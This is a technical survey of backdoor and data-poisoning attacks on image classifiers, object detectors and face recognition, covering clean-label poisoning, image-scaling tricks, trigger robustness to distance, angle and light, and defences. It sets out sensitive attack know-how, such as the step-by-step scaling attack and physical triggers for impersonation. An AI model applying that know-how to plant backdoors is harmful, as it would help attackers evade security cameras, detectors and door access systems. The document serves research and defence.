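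| Trigger | Correct labels, trigger visible | Correct labels, natural features obscured, trigger pasted | Wrong labels, trigger pasted | Wrong labels, trigger photographed | Correct labels, gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.3 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Fake beard | 0.0 | 1.0 | 59.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tennis ball | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26.6 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Phone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 56.4 | 61.5 |

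Pasted sunglasses did much worse here than in the experiments of Wenger and colleagues, where they worked about as well as real ones. The poisoning rate may explain the difference, since Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of their data.

The paper concludes that clean-label poisoning can beat dirty-label poisoning in hard cases, but the table supports this only weakly. The leads of 2 and 5 points come from three runs each, on one pair of classes per trigger, and the 2-point lead is well within the variation between runs. The two attacks also use the same number of poisoned images but different numbers of trigger photographs. The dirty-label attacker uses about 30 photographs of the cat with the ball, while the clean-label attacker computes the perturbation from half of all the photographs taken with that trigger, which for the cat is more than 200 on average. The researchers then measure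 the ASR on all the trigger photographs, including the half used to compute the perturbation. Still, it is striking that 30 correctly labelled face pictures without any visible sunglasses did as well as 30 mislabelled ones.

When Dao and colleagues amplified the perturbations, they could make out the shape of the sunglasses and the beard, and several tennis balls in a picture of a koala. So the trigger is present in the training data, but too faint for a reviewer to notice. Automated defences did somewhat better. Of the 15 they tried, two that filter the training data removed some of the poisoned pictures, though often along with many clean ones, and one that repairs the trained model worked well. Most of the others failed.

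The attack is meant to make the model misidentify only the source as the CEO, not a colleague who wears similar sunglasses. In practice, other people wearing the trigger can also activate the backdoor. Dao and colleagues call this false activation a key limitation and took 8,104 extra photographs to study it. To reduce it, they add "repel" terms to the attacker's objective, which make the model less sensitive to the trigger on anyone but the source. To use these terms, the attacker must foresee who else might wear the trigger.

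### Changing the picture after the review

Object detectors give attackers another way to poison training data, because reviewers usually check a larger picture than the one the model trains on. Training software shrinks each image to a fixed size, such as 416 by 416 pixels, and nobody normally looks at the result. *TransCAB* (2022), also known as MACAB, uses this resizing to hide a person in a correctly annotated picture.

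Image-scaling attacks work because many scaling algorithms do not use all pixels equally, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Suppose the software shrinks an image to a fifth of its width and height. Each block of 25 pixels becomes one pixel, which simple linear scaling calculates from at most four of the original 25. An attacker can therefore control the small image by changing only those few pixels in the large one. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) had already applied this method to classifiers.

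In a detector's training image, the boxes also have to make sense before and after the shrinking. The attack in *TransCAB* achieves this as follows:

1. **Take the hidden picture.** The attacker photographs a scene with, say, a bicycle, a bystander and a person in the trigger T-shirt. This is the small image $T$ that the model will see.
2. **Make a clean replica.** With an ordinary retouching tool, the attacker removes the person in the T-shirt and fills in the background. A larger version of this picture, $S$, is what the reviewer will see.
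3. **Annotate the replica.** The attacker draws correct boxes around the bicycle and the bystander.
4. **Embed the hidden picture.** The attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes the large picture shrink to the hidden one:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the largest error the attacker accepts in any pixel of the small image.

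When the software shrinks the picture, the person in the T-shirt appears without a box. The model therefore trains on a dirty-label image even though the reviewer saw a clean-label one, and the learning signal is as strong as in ordinary dirty-label poisoning. For a misclassification attack, the replica shows a dining table in the person's place, so the box labelled "dining table" surrounds the person after shrinking.

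When the researchers replaced the replica with unrelated pictures, the boxes no longer matched the hidden scene. The disappearance attack still worked, but it made other people and bicycles disappear as well as the wearer. The misclassification attack had an ASR of almost 0%.

They tested the attack with a blue bear T-shirt like the one that Ma and colleagues used, in 16 videos with 10,798 frames. The training set had 14,041 images, of which they poisoned as few as 20, or 0.14%. They define the ASR as the probability that the detector misses the wearer or, for misclassification, gives the wearer the target class. With 20 randomly chosen poisoned images, YOLOv4 models had a disappearance ASR of 59% to 94%. The better sets showed more people from the front, where the bear is visible, and covered the scenes more evenly. Three sets that met these criteria averaged 90 to 94%, although individual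 videos ranged from 52 to 100%. One of the three has the same average as the best random set, 94.26%, so it may be the random set from which they derived the criteria.

The attacker does not need to know the exact detector. Images made for YOLOv4 had an ASR of 86% on YOLOv3, but only 36% on CenterNet, another one-stage detector. At 0.5% poisoning, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time on both YOLOv4 and CenterNet. Ma and colleagues write that at small poisoning rates, the attack is possible only against one-stage detectors. The misclassification results in *TransCAB* are hard to reconcile with this, because 20 images gave an ASR of about 93% on the two-stage Faster R-CNN, while YOLOv4 and CenterNet needed more images.

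The attacker does need to know the input size and the scaling function. Most users keep the defaults, and YOLOv4 has only three common sizes, so an attacker could prepare 20 images for each. But a user can defeat the attack without knowing about it by choosing an unusual size. *TransCAB* recommends shrinking every picture first to a random intermediate size and then to the final one. The first step reads different pixels from those the attacker changed and mixes them with their neighbours, so the hidden person never appears. The intermediate width and height should not be whole multiples of the final ones, because the attack can occasionally survive if they are. The paper reports that this defence worked in its experiments but gives no figures. Ma and colleagues agree that random double resizing trivially defeats the attack.

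Scaling attacks have other easy remedies. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels before shrinking an image, completely removed the attacks it studied and slowed processing by only a couple of per cent. Even then, only some machine-learning platforms were vulnerable by default. A reviewer could also look at the images after the software has shrunk them.

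Finding the poisoned images is harder than making them harmless. One detection method shrinks a picture, enlarges it and compares the result with the original. This exposes an attack that hides one scene in a completely different one, but here the hidden and visible scenes differ only where the person stood. In a test on 34 poisoned and 34 clean images, versions of this method missed between 38% and 76% of the poisoned ones.

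### What correct labels cost the attacker

*HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on defences, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones. *Mirage* (2026), which presents an attack on laser-scanning object detectors, similarly says that an attacker can put the link between trigger and target directly into the training data only by forging annotations.

An attack with correct labels can require few poisoned images but a large share of the target class. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, reached an ASR of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled poisoned images out of 50,000. They didn't need a model of their own to design the trigger, but it was digital. Dao and colleagues, who used a real tennis ball, needed a larger share of the target class. At the same perturbation limit as before, gradient matching had an ASR of 17% with 2.5% of the koala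 pictures poisoned, 65% with 10% and 93% with 30%. Thirty per cent is only about 80 pictures, but they must all come from the target class, because a clean-label attacker can't use any others.

The need to know the victim's model is a more serious obstacle. When Dao and colleagues crafted the perturbations on one architecture and trained the victim on another, the ASR never exceeded 2.4%. Crafting them on four architectures together raised the ASR to 87–94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth. However, the victim's architecture was always one of the four, so this does not show that the attack would work on a model the attacker had not anticipated. Dirty-label attackers do not need this knowledge, and Chen and colleagues planted their backdoor without it.

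Even with the right model, the outcome depends on which pictures the attacker poisons. In *TransCAB*, this choice caused a 35-point difference between 20-image sets. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues) criticises early clean-label attacks for picking images at random when some contribute far more than others. An attacker who only supplies data cannot test the choice on the victim's model before the model goes into use.

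## How lighting, angle and distance affect the trigger

A physical trigger reaches the backdoored model through a camera. A sticker keeps its size, shape and colour, but its pixels in the image change with the lighting, the camera and the camera's position. The attack works only if the model responds to those pixels as it did to the trigger in training.

### From the object to the model's input

A red sticker used as a trigger reflects the red part of whatever light falls on it, so its colour in the picture differs between midday sun, an orange street lamp and car headlights. Cameras automatically correct only some of this difference. A trigger made of matte paper looks much the same from most sides because the paper scatters light in all directions, while glossy vinyl can mirror the sun and turn partly white. Fabric creases, which bends the pattern and adds shadows.

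The lens then projects the scene onto the sensor, and this determines the trigger's size and shape. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, a flat object facing the camera has a width in pixels of

$$w=\frac{f\,W}{Z},$$

where $W$ is its real width, $Z$ is its distance from the camera and $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a sticker 10 cm wide spans 24 pixels at 5 m, 12 at 10 m and 4 at 30 m. If the camera sees the sticker from the side, its width also shrinks by the cosine of the viewing angle, measured from the head-on direction. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the sticker looks half as wide but just as tall.

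The sticker also blurs when it is out of focus. Each point spreads over several pixels, which softens the edges and lowers the contrast of fine detail. Movement smears the image in one direction. If someone wearing the sticker walks across the view at 1.5 m per second, 5 m from the camera, the sticker moves 3 cm during an exposure of 1/50 of a second, or about 7 of its 24 pixels. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, it moves less than half a pixel. Motion blur is therefore mostly a problem in poor light, when the camera needs long exposures.

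The exposure also sets the brightness of the whole picture. If it is too long, bright areas turn white. If it is too short, the trigger's colours become a few nearly identical dark shades. The sensor adds random noise, which is more noticeable in the dark because there is less light to outweigh it. Compression discards fine detail, and common image and video formats often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The colour of a small sticker can therefore blend into its surroundings while its outline stays visible.

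Finally, software shrinks the frame to the model's input size. Shrinking it from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide divides every width by three. The table shows how many pixels of the 10 cm sticker are left.

| Distance | Facing the camera | At 60 degrees | Facing the camera, after resizing | At 60 degrees, after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 24 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 m | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 m | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

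A car travelling at 50 km/h gets from 30 m to 5 m in 1.8 seconds. A camera that takes 30 frames per second captures about 54 frames in that time, but the sticker covers very few pixels in most of them. It reaches 4 pixels after resizing only at 10 m, and the car gets from there to 5 m in 0.36 seconds, or about 11 frames. The attacker can compensate with a larger trigger, since an object 60 cm wide looks as large at 30 m as the sticker does at 5 m. Detectors also reduce the resolution further inside the network, and *DETOUR* warns that very small triggers often disappear at that stage.

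### When the trigger no longer matches the training images

Li and colleagues shifted and darkened a small trigger in 32-pixel images to test the effects of its location and appearance separately. They define location as the position of the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that covers the trigger. Appearance means the colours and arrangement of the pixels inside that box. Both change when a camera moves closer or to one side.

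Li and colleagues also tested changes to the whole image. On a VGG-19 network with a standard backdoor, flipping each test image from left to right cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.1%. Shrinking the image by four pixels and placing it at a random position on a black background of the original size cut it to 1.6%. This shrinks the trigger as much as moving the camera only 14% further away would, though the random placement also shifts the trigger. Li and colleagues propose these changes as an easy defence, since a user can make them without knowing what the trigger is.

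In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, a longer version of the study, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) examined why flipping or shrinking an image stopped the trigger from working. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a model's answer. When the trigger was in its usual corner, the maps mainly highlighted the trigger. After a flip or a shrink, they highlighted the structure of the pictured object, and the model gave the correct label. The backdoor depended on those particular pixels appearing in that corner.

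Part of this fragility comes from the experimental set-up. Li and colleagues added the trigger after randomly cropping the training images, so it was always in the same place. An attacker who controls only the data has to add the trigger before handing over the images. If the victim then randomly crops and flips them, as is common, the trigger's position varies during training.

The size of the trigger also matters. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a shift of three pixels was as wide as the trigger. *DETOUR* reports a similar experiment on DETR, a transformer-based object detector, with a trigger 50 pixels wide in the top left corner of the image. The ASR averaged about 83% when the researchers moved the trigger a few pixels at a time around that corner, but only 5.9% over positions across the whole image. They also trained a detector with a 50-pixel trigger and resized the trigger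 at test time. The ASR was 87% at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. By the pinhole formula, this backdoor would usually still work with the camera at half the original distance, but rarely at five times that distance.

### Training on transformed triggers

The usual remedy is to vary the trigger during training. In the notation of the training objective given earlier, with clean images $x_i$ and poisoned images $x'_j$, it becomes

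$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\ell(\theta,t(x'_j),y_t)\big],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, from a set $\mathcal{T}$ that the attacker chooses. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ means that the loss should be small on average over all these transformations. Makers of adversarial patches average over transformations in the same way.

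Calculating the expectation exactly would require every possible version of every poisoned image, so Li and colleagues instead draw one random transformation each time an image comes up in training. Over many rounds, the model sees a wide sample. When they trained with random flips and shrinking, their backdoor kept an ASR of 100% on flipped or shrunken test images. For this test they also transformed the clean training images, because otherwise the model might have learned to treat a by-product of the transformation, such as a black margin, as a second trigger.

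Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, applied the remedy to face recognition with real objects. They call their method PTB, short for "physical transformations for backdoors". It uses five transformations:

- scaling the image by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, to imitate distance
- tilting it by up to 90 degrees, sideways or up and down, to imitate the camera's angle
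- rotating it in its own plane, as when the wearer tilts their head
- changing the brightness
- adding random noise

In each training round, every poisoned image has a 50% chance of staying unchanged, so that the backdoor also works in ordinary conditions.

The experiment used 100 people from a dataset of faces in YouTube videos. The last three layers of VGGFace, a standard face recognition network, were retrained on 100 pictures of each person. The attack needed only 50 poisoned photographs, or 0.5% of the data. The attacker then posed for photographs in a "simple" scene with normal conditions and a "complex" scene with difficult ones. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of these photographs that the model identified as the target person, averaged over five choices of target.

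| Trigger | Simple scene, without PTB | Simple scene, with PTB | Complex scene, without PTB | Complex scene, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Black triangle on forehead | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Black square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

The ordinary backdoor's results in the simple scene barely indicate how badly it does in the complex one. Xue and colleagues make this criticism of the face experiments by Wenger and colleagues, in which volunteers faced the camera at a suitable distance. The chin result is encouraging for an attacker, since Wenger and colleagues had found that the trigger's position on the face was critical.

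Xue and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned photographs from 5 to 100, with one target person and the black square. In the complex scene, 50 photographs gave an ASR of 90% with PTB and 15% without it. Adding more photographs did not make the ordinary backdoor effective, so varying the training images helped the attack far more than adding to their number.

Xue, He and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second face dataset in *PTB*, the journal version. In complex conditions, the attack success rate was 78 to 86% with the method and 13 to 21% without it.

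These effects are large, but the result for each setting is based on only 20 photographs. The complex scene also combines several difficulties, so the results don't show whether the ordinary backdoor failed because of the angle, the distance or the light. Xue and colleagues tested different triggers, positions and numbers of photographs, but did not remove the five transformations one at a time to see which matter.

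The scaling is also modest, with factors of 0.8 to 1.2 that imitate a camera at about 0.8 to 1.25 times the original distance. That may be enough for a door lock, where people stand in roughly the same place, but the distance to a road sign shrinks sixfold as a car approaches from 30 m to 5 m. Xue and colleagues describe their attack as data poisoning, but transforming the images anew in every round requires control of the training. An attacker who controls only the data would have to supply a fixed set of varied images, which might not cover enough variation.

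### Distance and angle in object detectors

The most systematic measurements for object detectors come from *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a backdoor that either floods the output with false boxes or makes all objects vanish. The attack requires control of the training. The researchers tested it on YOLOv5, filming the trigger in five angle regions between 15 and 165 degrees and five distance regions between 1 and 5 m. They recorded 100 consecutive frames in each region and measured the share in which the attack worked.

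The researchers first tried four fixed patterns as triggers: a cartoon kitten, a chessboard, a picture of a basketball and a random pattern. They then used a diffusion model to add varied basketballs to the training images, trained another model on those images, and tested it with a real ball. The table compares the picture of the ball with the real one.

| Test | Trigger | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 | Average |
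|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle (15 to 165 degrees) | Fixed picture | 15% | 55% | 95% | 60% | 14% | 48% |
| Angle (15 to 165 degrees) | Real ball | 58% | 85% | 92% | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Distance (1 to 5 m) | Fixed picture | 54% | 90% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 38% |
| Distance (1 to 5 m) | Real ball | 54% | 96% | 98% | 87% | 41% | 75% |

The fixed picture worked as well as the ball when seen head-on. In the farthest region, all four fixed patterns failed completely, while the ball still worked in 41% of frames. Every trigger also did worse in the nearest region than in the next one, perhaps because the models had mostly learned the trigger sizes in their training images. By default, the fixed trigger took up an eighth of the image's width, and a real object appears that size at only one distance.

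Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to training on varied triggers, but the comparison changes the object as well as the training. A ball looks round and equally wide from every side, while a flat print at 15 degrees to the camera's line of sight appears only about a quarter as wide as it does face-on. Testing a flat print with a model trained on varied versions of it would have separated the two explanations. The use of consecutive frames also makes the numbers less reliable than they appear, as in the video tests by Ma and colleagues.

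*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* concentrates on trigger size. Its backdoor makes YOLOv5 fail to detect people, and its trigger is a picture of a face. When the researchers pasted the trigger at one fixed size per model, from 20 to 120 pixels, the ASR was between 31% and 50%. When they scaled it to the size of each person, the ASR was 86%, and the detector's average precision for people without the trigger stayed about the same. All these models had a poisoning rate of 10%, measured as a share of labelled boxes. At a poisoning rate of 2%, scaled triggers still had an ASR of 78%.

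The paper also reports a comparison close to the one Xue and colleagues left out. Detectors trained with only one kind of transformation reached an ASR of 21% for distance, 24% for rotation, 18% for brightness and 17% for noise. An earlier attack without any of these transformations reached 20%, so a single transformation made little difference. Detection is a different task from face recognition, though, and a detector must handle a much wider range of sizes.

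The researchers then used 3D software to render people in T-shirts with the trigger, which allowed them to change one condition at a time. They compared an earlier backdoor with their full method, which also trains on simulated disturbances. At 2 m, the earlier backdoor made the person disappear in 92% of images and the full method in 100%. At 12 m, the rates were 13% and 79%. Turning the person weakened the full method more than distance did, reducing its success rate to 75% at 30 degrees and 29% at 60 degrees. Each percentage probably comes from just 24 images, since all are multiples of one twenty-fourth.

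Going from 2 m to 12 m shrinks the trigger to a sixth of its width and height, while a 60-degree turn only halves its width. The turn still weakens the trigger at least as much, because the scaled triggers in training showed the model smaller triggers but not narrower ones on the side of a body.

*DETOUR* trains the backdoor on a mug seen from several sides, at varying sizes and positions. To test it, the researchers moved the mug across the test images in steps of 50 pixels, chose a view at random at each position, and averaged the attack success rate over all positions. Across six kinds of attack, the average was 91% for a mug 50 pixels wide and 87% for one 70 pixels wide. A backdoor trained with its trigger always in the top left corner averaged 21% and 19% at those sizes, although it did as well as the mug when the 50-pixel trigger was in that corner.

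This is good evidence that varied training stops a backdoor from depending on a fixed trigger position. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor would work on camera images, because the researchers inserted the mug into the test images with software, so the tests did not include the lighting, focus and noise of a new photograph. The averages also do not show whether some views of the mug worked better than others. The attack used high poisoning rates, 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance, which only an attacker who controls the training could hope to keep undetected.

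### Night, rain, motion blur and long range

Most of the evidence on bad weather and poor light is simulated. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* pasted triggers into ordinary photographs and added disturbances. It compared a backdoor trained only on scaled triggers with one trained using the full method, which adds optimized disturbances during training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of each.

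| Disturbance | Scaled triggers only | With optimized disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 81% |
| Strong random noise (variance 0.3) | 59% | 82% |
| Motion blur, degree 20 | 76% | 81% |
| Motion blur, degree 50 | 21% | 34% |
| Heaviest simulated rain | 69% | 76% |
| Colour saturation reduced to 80% | 55% | 68% |
| Colour saturation reduced to 20% | 25% | 45% |
| Colour saturation raised to 120% | 16% | 38% |

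The extra training helped in every disturbed case, most of all against noise. It helped little against heavy motion blur, which destroys the pattern the model has to recognise. The sensitivity to colour is striking, but the paper uses saturation as a crude stand-in for lighting. At 120% saturation, an untampered detector's mean average precision on its normal task also fell from 53 to 40.

Real recordings partly support the rain results. The researchers printed the trigger on a T-shirt and filmed nine videos with a phone, three of them on a rooftop in the rain. Their full method hid the wearer from the detector in 61 to 78% of cases in the rain, compared with 36 to 63% on the same rooftop in sunshine and 41 to 69% indoors. Rain is unlikely to have helped the attack. Distance and angle probably differed between the videos and had more effect than the weather. The earlier backdoor did not exceed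 22% in any video.

These studies include almost no tests at night. The closest substitute is a very dim indoor scene rendered in 3D, where the full method succeeded in 88% of images and the earlier backdoor in 4%. Real night photography would add sensor noise, longer exposures and headlight glare. The full method did worse in very bright rendered scenes than in dark ones, succeeding in 58% of images indoors.

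The tests on detectors did not vary compression, although researchers have tested its effect on faces. They also did not include real motion blur under controlled conditions, such as blur from a camera on a moving car.

For driving, the most important gap in these tests may be long range. The grid by Zhang and colleagues ends at 5 m, and the renderings end at 12 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs more than 20 m to stop, so its detector has to find a stop sign from well beyond that distance. A trigger that hides the sign only within the last few metres may take effect too late, because the car could already be braking.

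## Glasses, stickers and other accessories in face recognition

Experiments on faces mostly show how physical triggers perform in favourable conditions. At an office door, a person stops a short distance from the camera, faces it and holds still, so the trigger is easier to see than it would be from a car. The attacker can also choose an accessory that suits the system, such as glasses, a sticker or a temporary tattoo.

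### Glasses on five people

Chen and colleagues trained DeepID, a face recognition network, on video frames of 1,283 people. Without a backdoor, it identified the person correctly in 97.83% of test pictures. To poison the training data, they pasted internet pictures of purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses onto faces and labelled the results as the target person. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the target with a confidence above 0.85. With 57 poisoned images and medium-sized glasses, the ASR was around 90% for both pairs, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

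Fifty-seven images are a tiny share of the 600,000 in the dataset, but they all go into one person's folder. The average person has about 470 pictures, so roughly a tenth of the folder would show other people in the same glasses. Chen and colleagues therefore tried making the glasses hard to see by blending them into the training images at 20% strength. They used full-strength glasses only in the test. The purple sunglasses still reached over 90% with 57 images. The black frames needed about ten times as many, perhaps because they cover less of the area around the eyes. Blending hides the glasses from a reviewer, who could still notice that the folder contains other people's faces.

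For the physical test, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles in each of two real pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs. They left out one person at a time and poisoned the training data with 20 photographs of the other four people and up to 180 images with faint pasted glasses. They then tested the model on the five photographs of the person left out, whose face had not appeared in training.

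The attack's success varied with the wearer, the accessory and the network. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached an attack success rate of 100% after 40 poisoned images, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses were less effective. After 80 poisoned images, at least one of each wearer's five photographs triggered the backdoor. One wearer of the reading glasses reached 100% with 20 poisoned images on VGG-Face, a pretrained network in which the researchers retrained only the last layer, but did not reach it with 200 on DeepID.

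Each of these percentages comes from five photographs, so one photograph changes it by 20 points. The experiment shows that a real pair of glasses can activate a backdoor on a new face, but gives little evidence of how often. An attacker who succeeds once in five tries could still get through a door that allows several attempts.

### Seven triggers on ten people

Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger test with their 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. They took three networks that could already recognise faces (VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50), gave each a new last layer with one output per volunteer, and retrained the last two layers. During training they flipped the images, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height. They repeated the attack with each volunteer as the target and averaged the results. The table gives these averages at a poisoning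 rate of 25%.

| Trigger | VGG16, ASR | VGG16, clean accuracy | DenseNet, ASR | DenseNet, clean accuracy | ResNet50, ASR | ResNet50, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 99% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 99% | 90% |
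| White tape | 98% | 98% | 81% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Bandana | 98% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Earrings | 69% | 92% | 85% | 63% | 58% | 89% |

The 10% without a backdoor probably comes from photographs of the target, who appears wearing the trigger in about one in ten test photographs.

For comparison, Wenger and colleagues tested a digital square, which reached 91%, 98% and 100% on the three networks. Most of the real objects did about as well. They report that every trigger except the earrings exceeded 90%, but white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet. The drop in clean accuracy also varied. Sunglasses barely lowered it on any network, while dots and tattoos lowered it by about ten points on ResNet50, which an owner who expected 99% would probably notice.

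On VGG16, the ASR of the six successful triggers rose quickly with the poisoning rate and levelled off at 98% or more, while clean accuracy stayed nearly perfect. The earrings reached an ASR of only 80% at a poisoning rate of 40%, and by then clean accuracy had fallen to 75%. A poisoning rate of 25% is far higher than the one Chen and colleagues needed, but the number of poisoned images differs much less, because 25% of this small dataset is about 143 photographs.

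Wenger and colleagues then added blur, noise and JPEG compression to the test photographs, each from barely visible to severe, without changing the training images. For most triggers, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high even when the model began to misidentify people without a trigger. This was clearest for the sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest triggers. For some of the others, the ASR fell along with accuracy on people without a trigger. In a separate test, the researchers used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, and software cut the faces out of the video. The ASR on these faces was 95%.

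These tests changed one thing at a time. The ordinary backdoors that Xue and colleagues tested mostly failed when awkward angles, distances and lighting were combined. The triggers in the table might work better, since Wenger and colleagues used more poisoned photographs and varied them during training, but no one has tested them under these combined conditions.

### Why earrings fail

Earrings worked poorly as triggers, while tattoos about as small worked well, so size does not explain the difference. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the position of the earrings was the cause. They first used class activation maps, a kind of saliency map. In a model with the earring backdoor, the highlighted area lay on the face whether or not the person wore the earrings.

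They then moved the earring around the picture with editing software and trained new models for each position. The attack success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face. They also moved the sunglasses and the bandana from the face to the neck. The table gives the results for all three objects.

| Trigger | Network | ASR, on the face | ASR, off the face | Clean accuracy, on the face | Clean accuracy, off the face |
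|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
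| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

On VGG16, the same earring had an attack success rate (ASR) of 69% on the ear and 99% on the face, so its appearance did not cause the lower rate. On DenseNet, the ASR stayed high when the triggers were off the face, and even rose for the sunglasses, but clean accuracy collapsed. Wenger and colleagues found that when such models misclassified clean photographs, they often classified them as the target. A model that predicts the target too often will also have a high ASR, even if it has learned little about the trigger.

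This follows from the makeup of the training data. At a poisoning rate of 25%, each volunteer appears in about 43 clean photographs labeled with their own name and 14 poisoned ones labeled with the target's. If the network barely detects the earrings, it has little to distinguish the two groups. It can then reduce its errors on the poisoned photographs only by using some incidental feature of those faces, and that feature will also appear in clean photographs.

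The result may depend on how Wenger and colleagues trained their models. Most of the layers came from networks trained to tell faces apart, and such training does little to preserve details beside the face. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) used 50 accessories, including hats and bow ties, as triggers for backdoors in DeepID networks. The networks misclassified 99% of triggered images on average. The accessories were pasted into the images, so this is not evidence about real ones, but it suggests that a trigger need not always be on the face.

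### How far the results carry

In the main experiment, the attacker can poison pictures of everyone in the dataset. To test a weaker attacker, Wenger and colleagues added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures and let the attacker supply photographs of the volunteers only. A quarter of these photographs showed the trigger, and the target was one of the public figures. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for sunglasses, 99% for the filled-in tattoo, 98% for the bandana and 97% for the outline tattoo, but 85% for the dots and 68% for white tape. In a few tests with up to 500 people in the dataset, the ASR for sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

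An attacker who controls only a small part of the data can therefore succeed with a large accessory. However, the same ten people wore the triggers in the training and test photographs, so the experiment does not show what happens when a stranger wears the sunglasses, a case in which Chen and colleagues got mixed results. Attackers who plan to wear the trigger themselves can avoid this problem by supplying photographs of themselves wearing it, but those who want to give the glasses to an accomplice may not be able to.

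The photographs were also mostly well-lit and taken from the front. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, criticise earlier work on faces for using identical triggers in training and in use. Reusing a trigger is less of a problem when the attacker can bring the same object, such as a pair of sunglasses, though it will still look different under another light.

Accessories other than the one the attacker chose can sometimes set off a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues tested 26 other accessories on their bandana backdoor, and more than half of them set it off over 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues, however, never saw the wrong pair of glasses set off their backdoors.

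The biggest limitation is that all these models choose from a fixed list of people, all of whom are in the training data. Modern face recognition systems usually work differently.

### Matching faces instead of naming them

A company that used one of these classifiers would have to retrain it whenever someone joined. Modern systems instead use a feature extractor, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. The developer trains it on thousands of people so that two pictures of the same person give similar embeddings and pictures of different people do not. A new employee enrols by having a photograph taken, and the system stores its embedding $e_1$. When someone later claims to be that employee, the system computes a new embedding $e_2$ and accepts the claim if the two point in nearly the same direction:

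$$\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|}\ \ge\ \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. The left-hand side, the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

This removes the attacker's usual target. The company's CEO is probably not in the extractor's training data, so the attacker has no "CEO" label to put on the poisoned photographs. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of complete face recognition systems, describes two main ways around this problem.

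In an all-to-one attack, the backdoor makes the extractor give similar embeddings to all faces with the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to training pictures of many people and labels them all as one person. That person need not use the finished system, because the label only serves to group the triggered faces in the embedding space. An insider then enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wears it can pass as the insider.

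In a master face attack, a face with the trigger matches many people who enrolled normally, so the attacker needs no insider. This is difficult because one embedding must be close to many others. If the embeddings of 100 people are perpendicular to each other, a single embedding equally close to all of them can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 with each, far too low for a match. Real embeddings are not all perpendicular, but when Le Roux and colleagues tried the attack, its success rate still never exceeded 15.2%.

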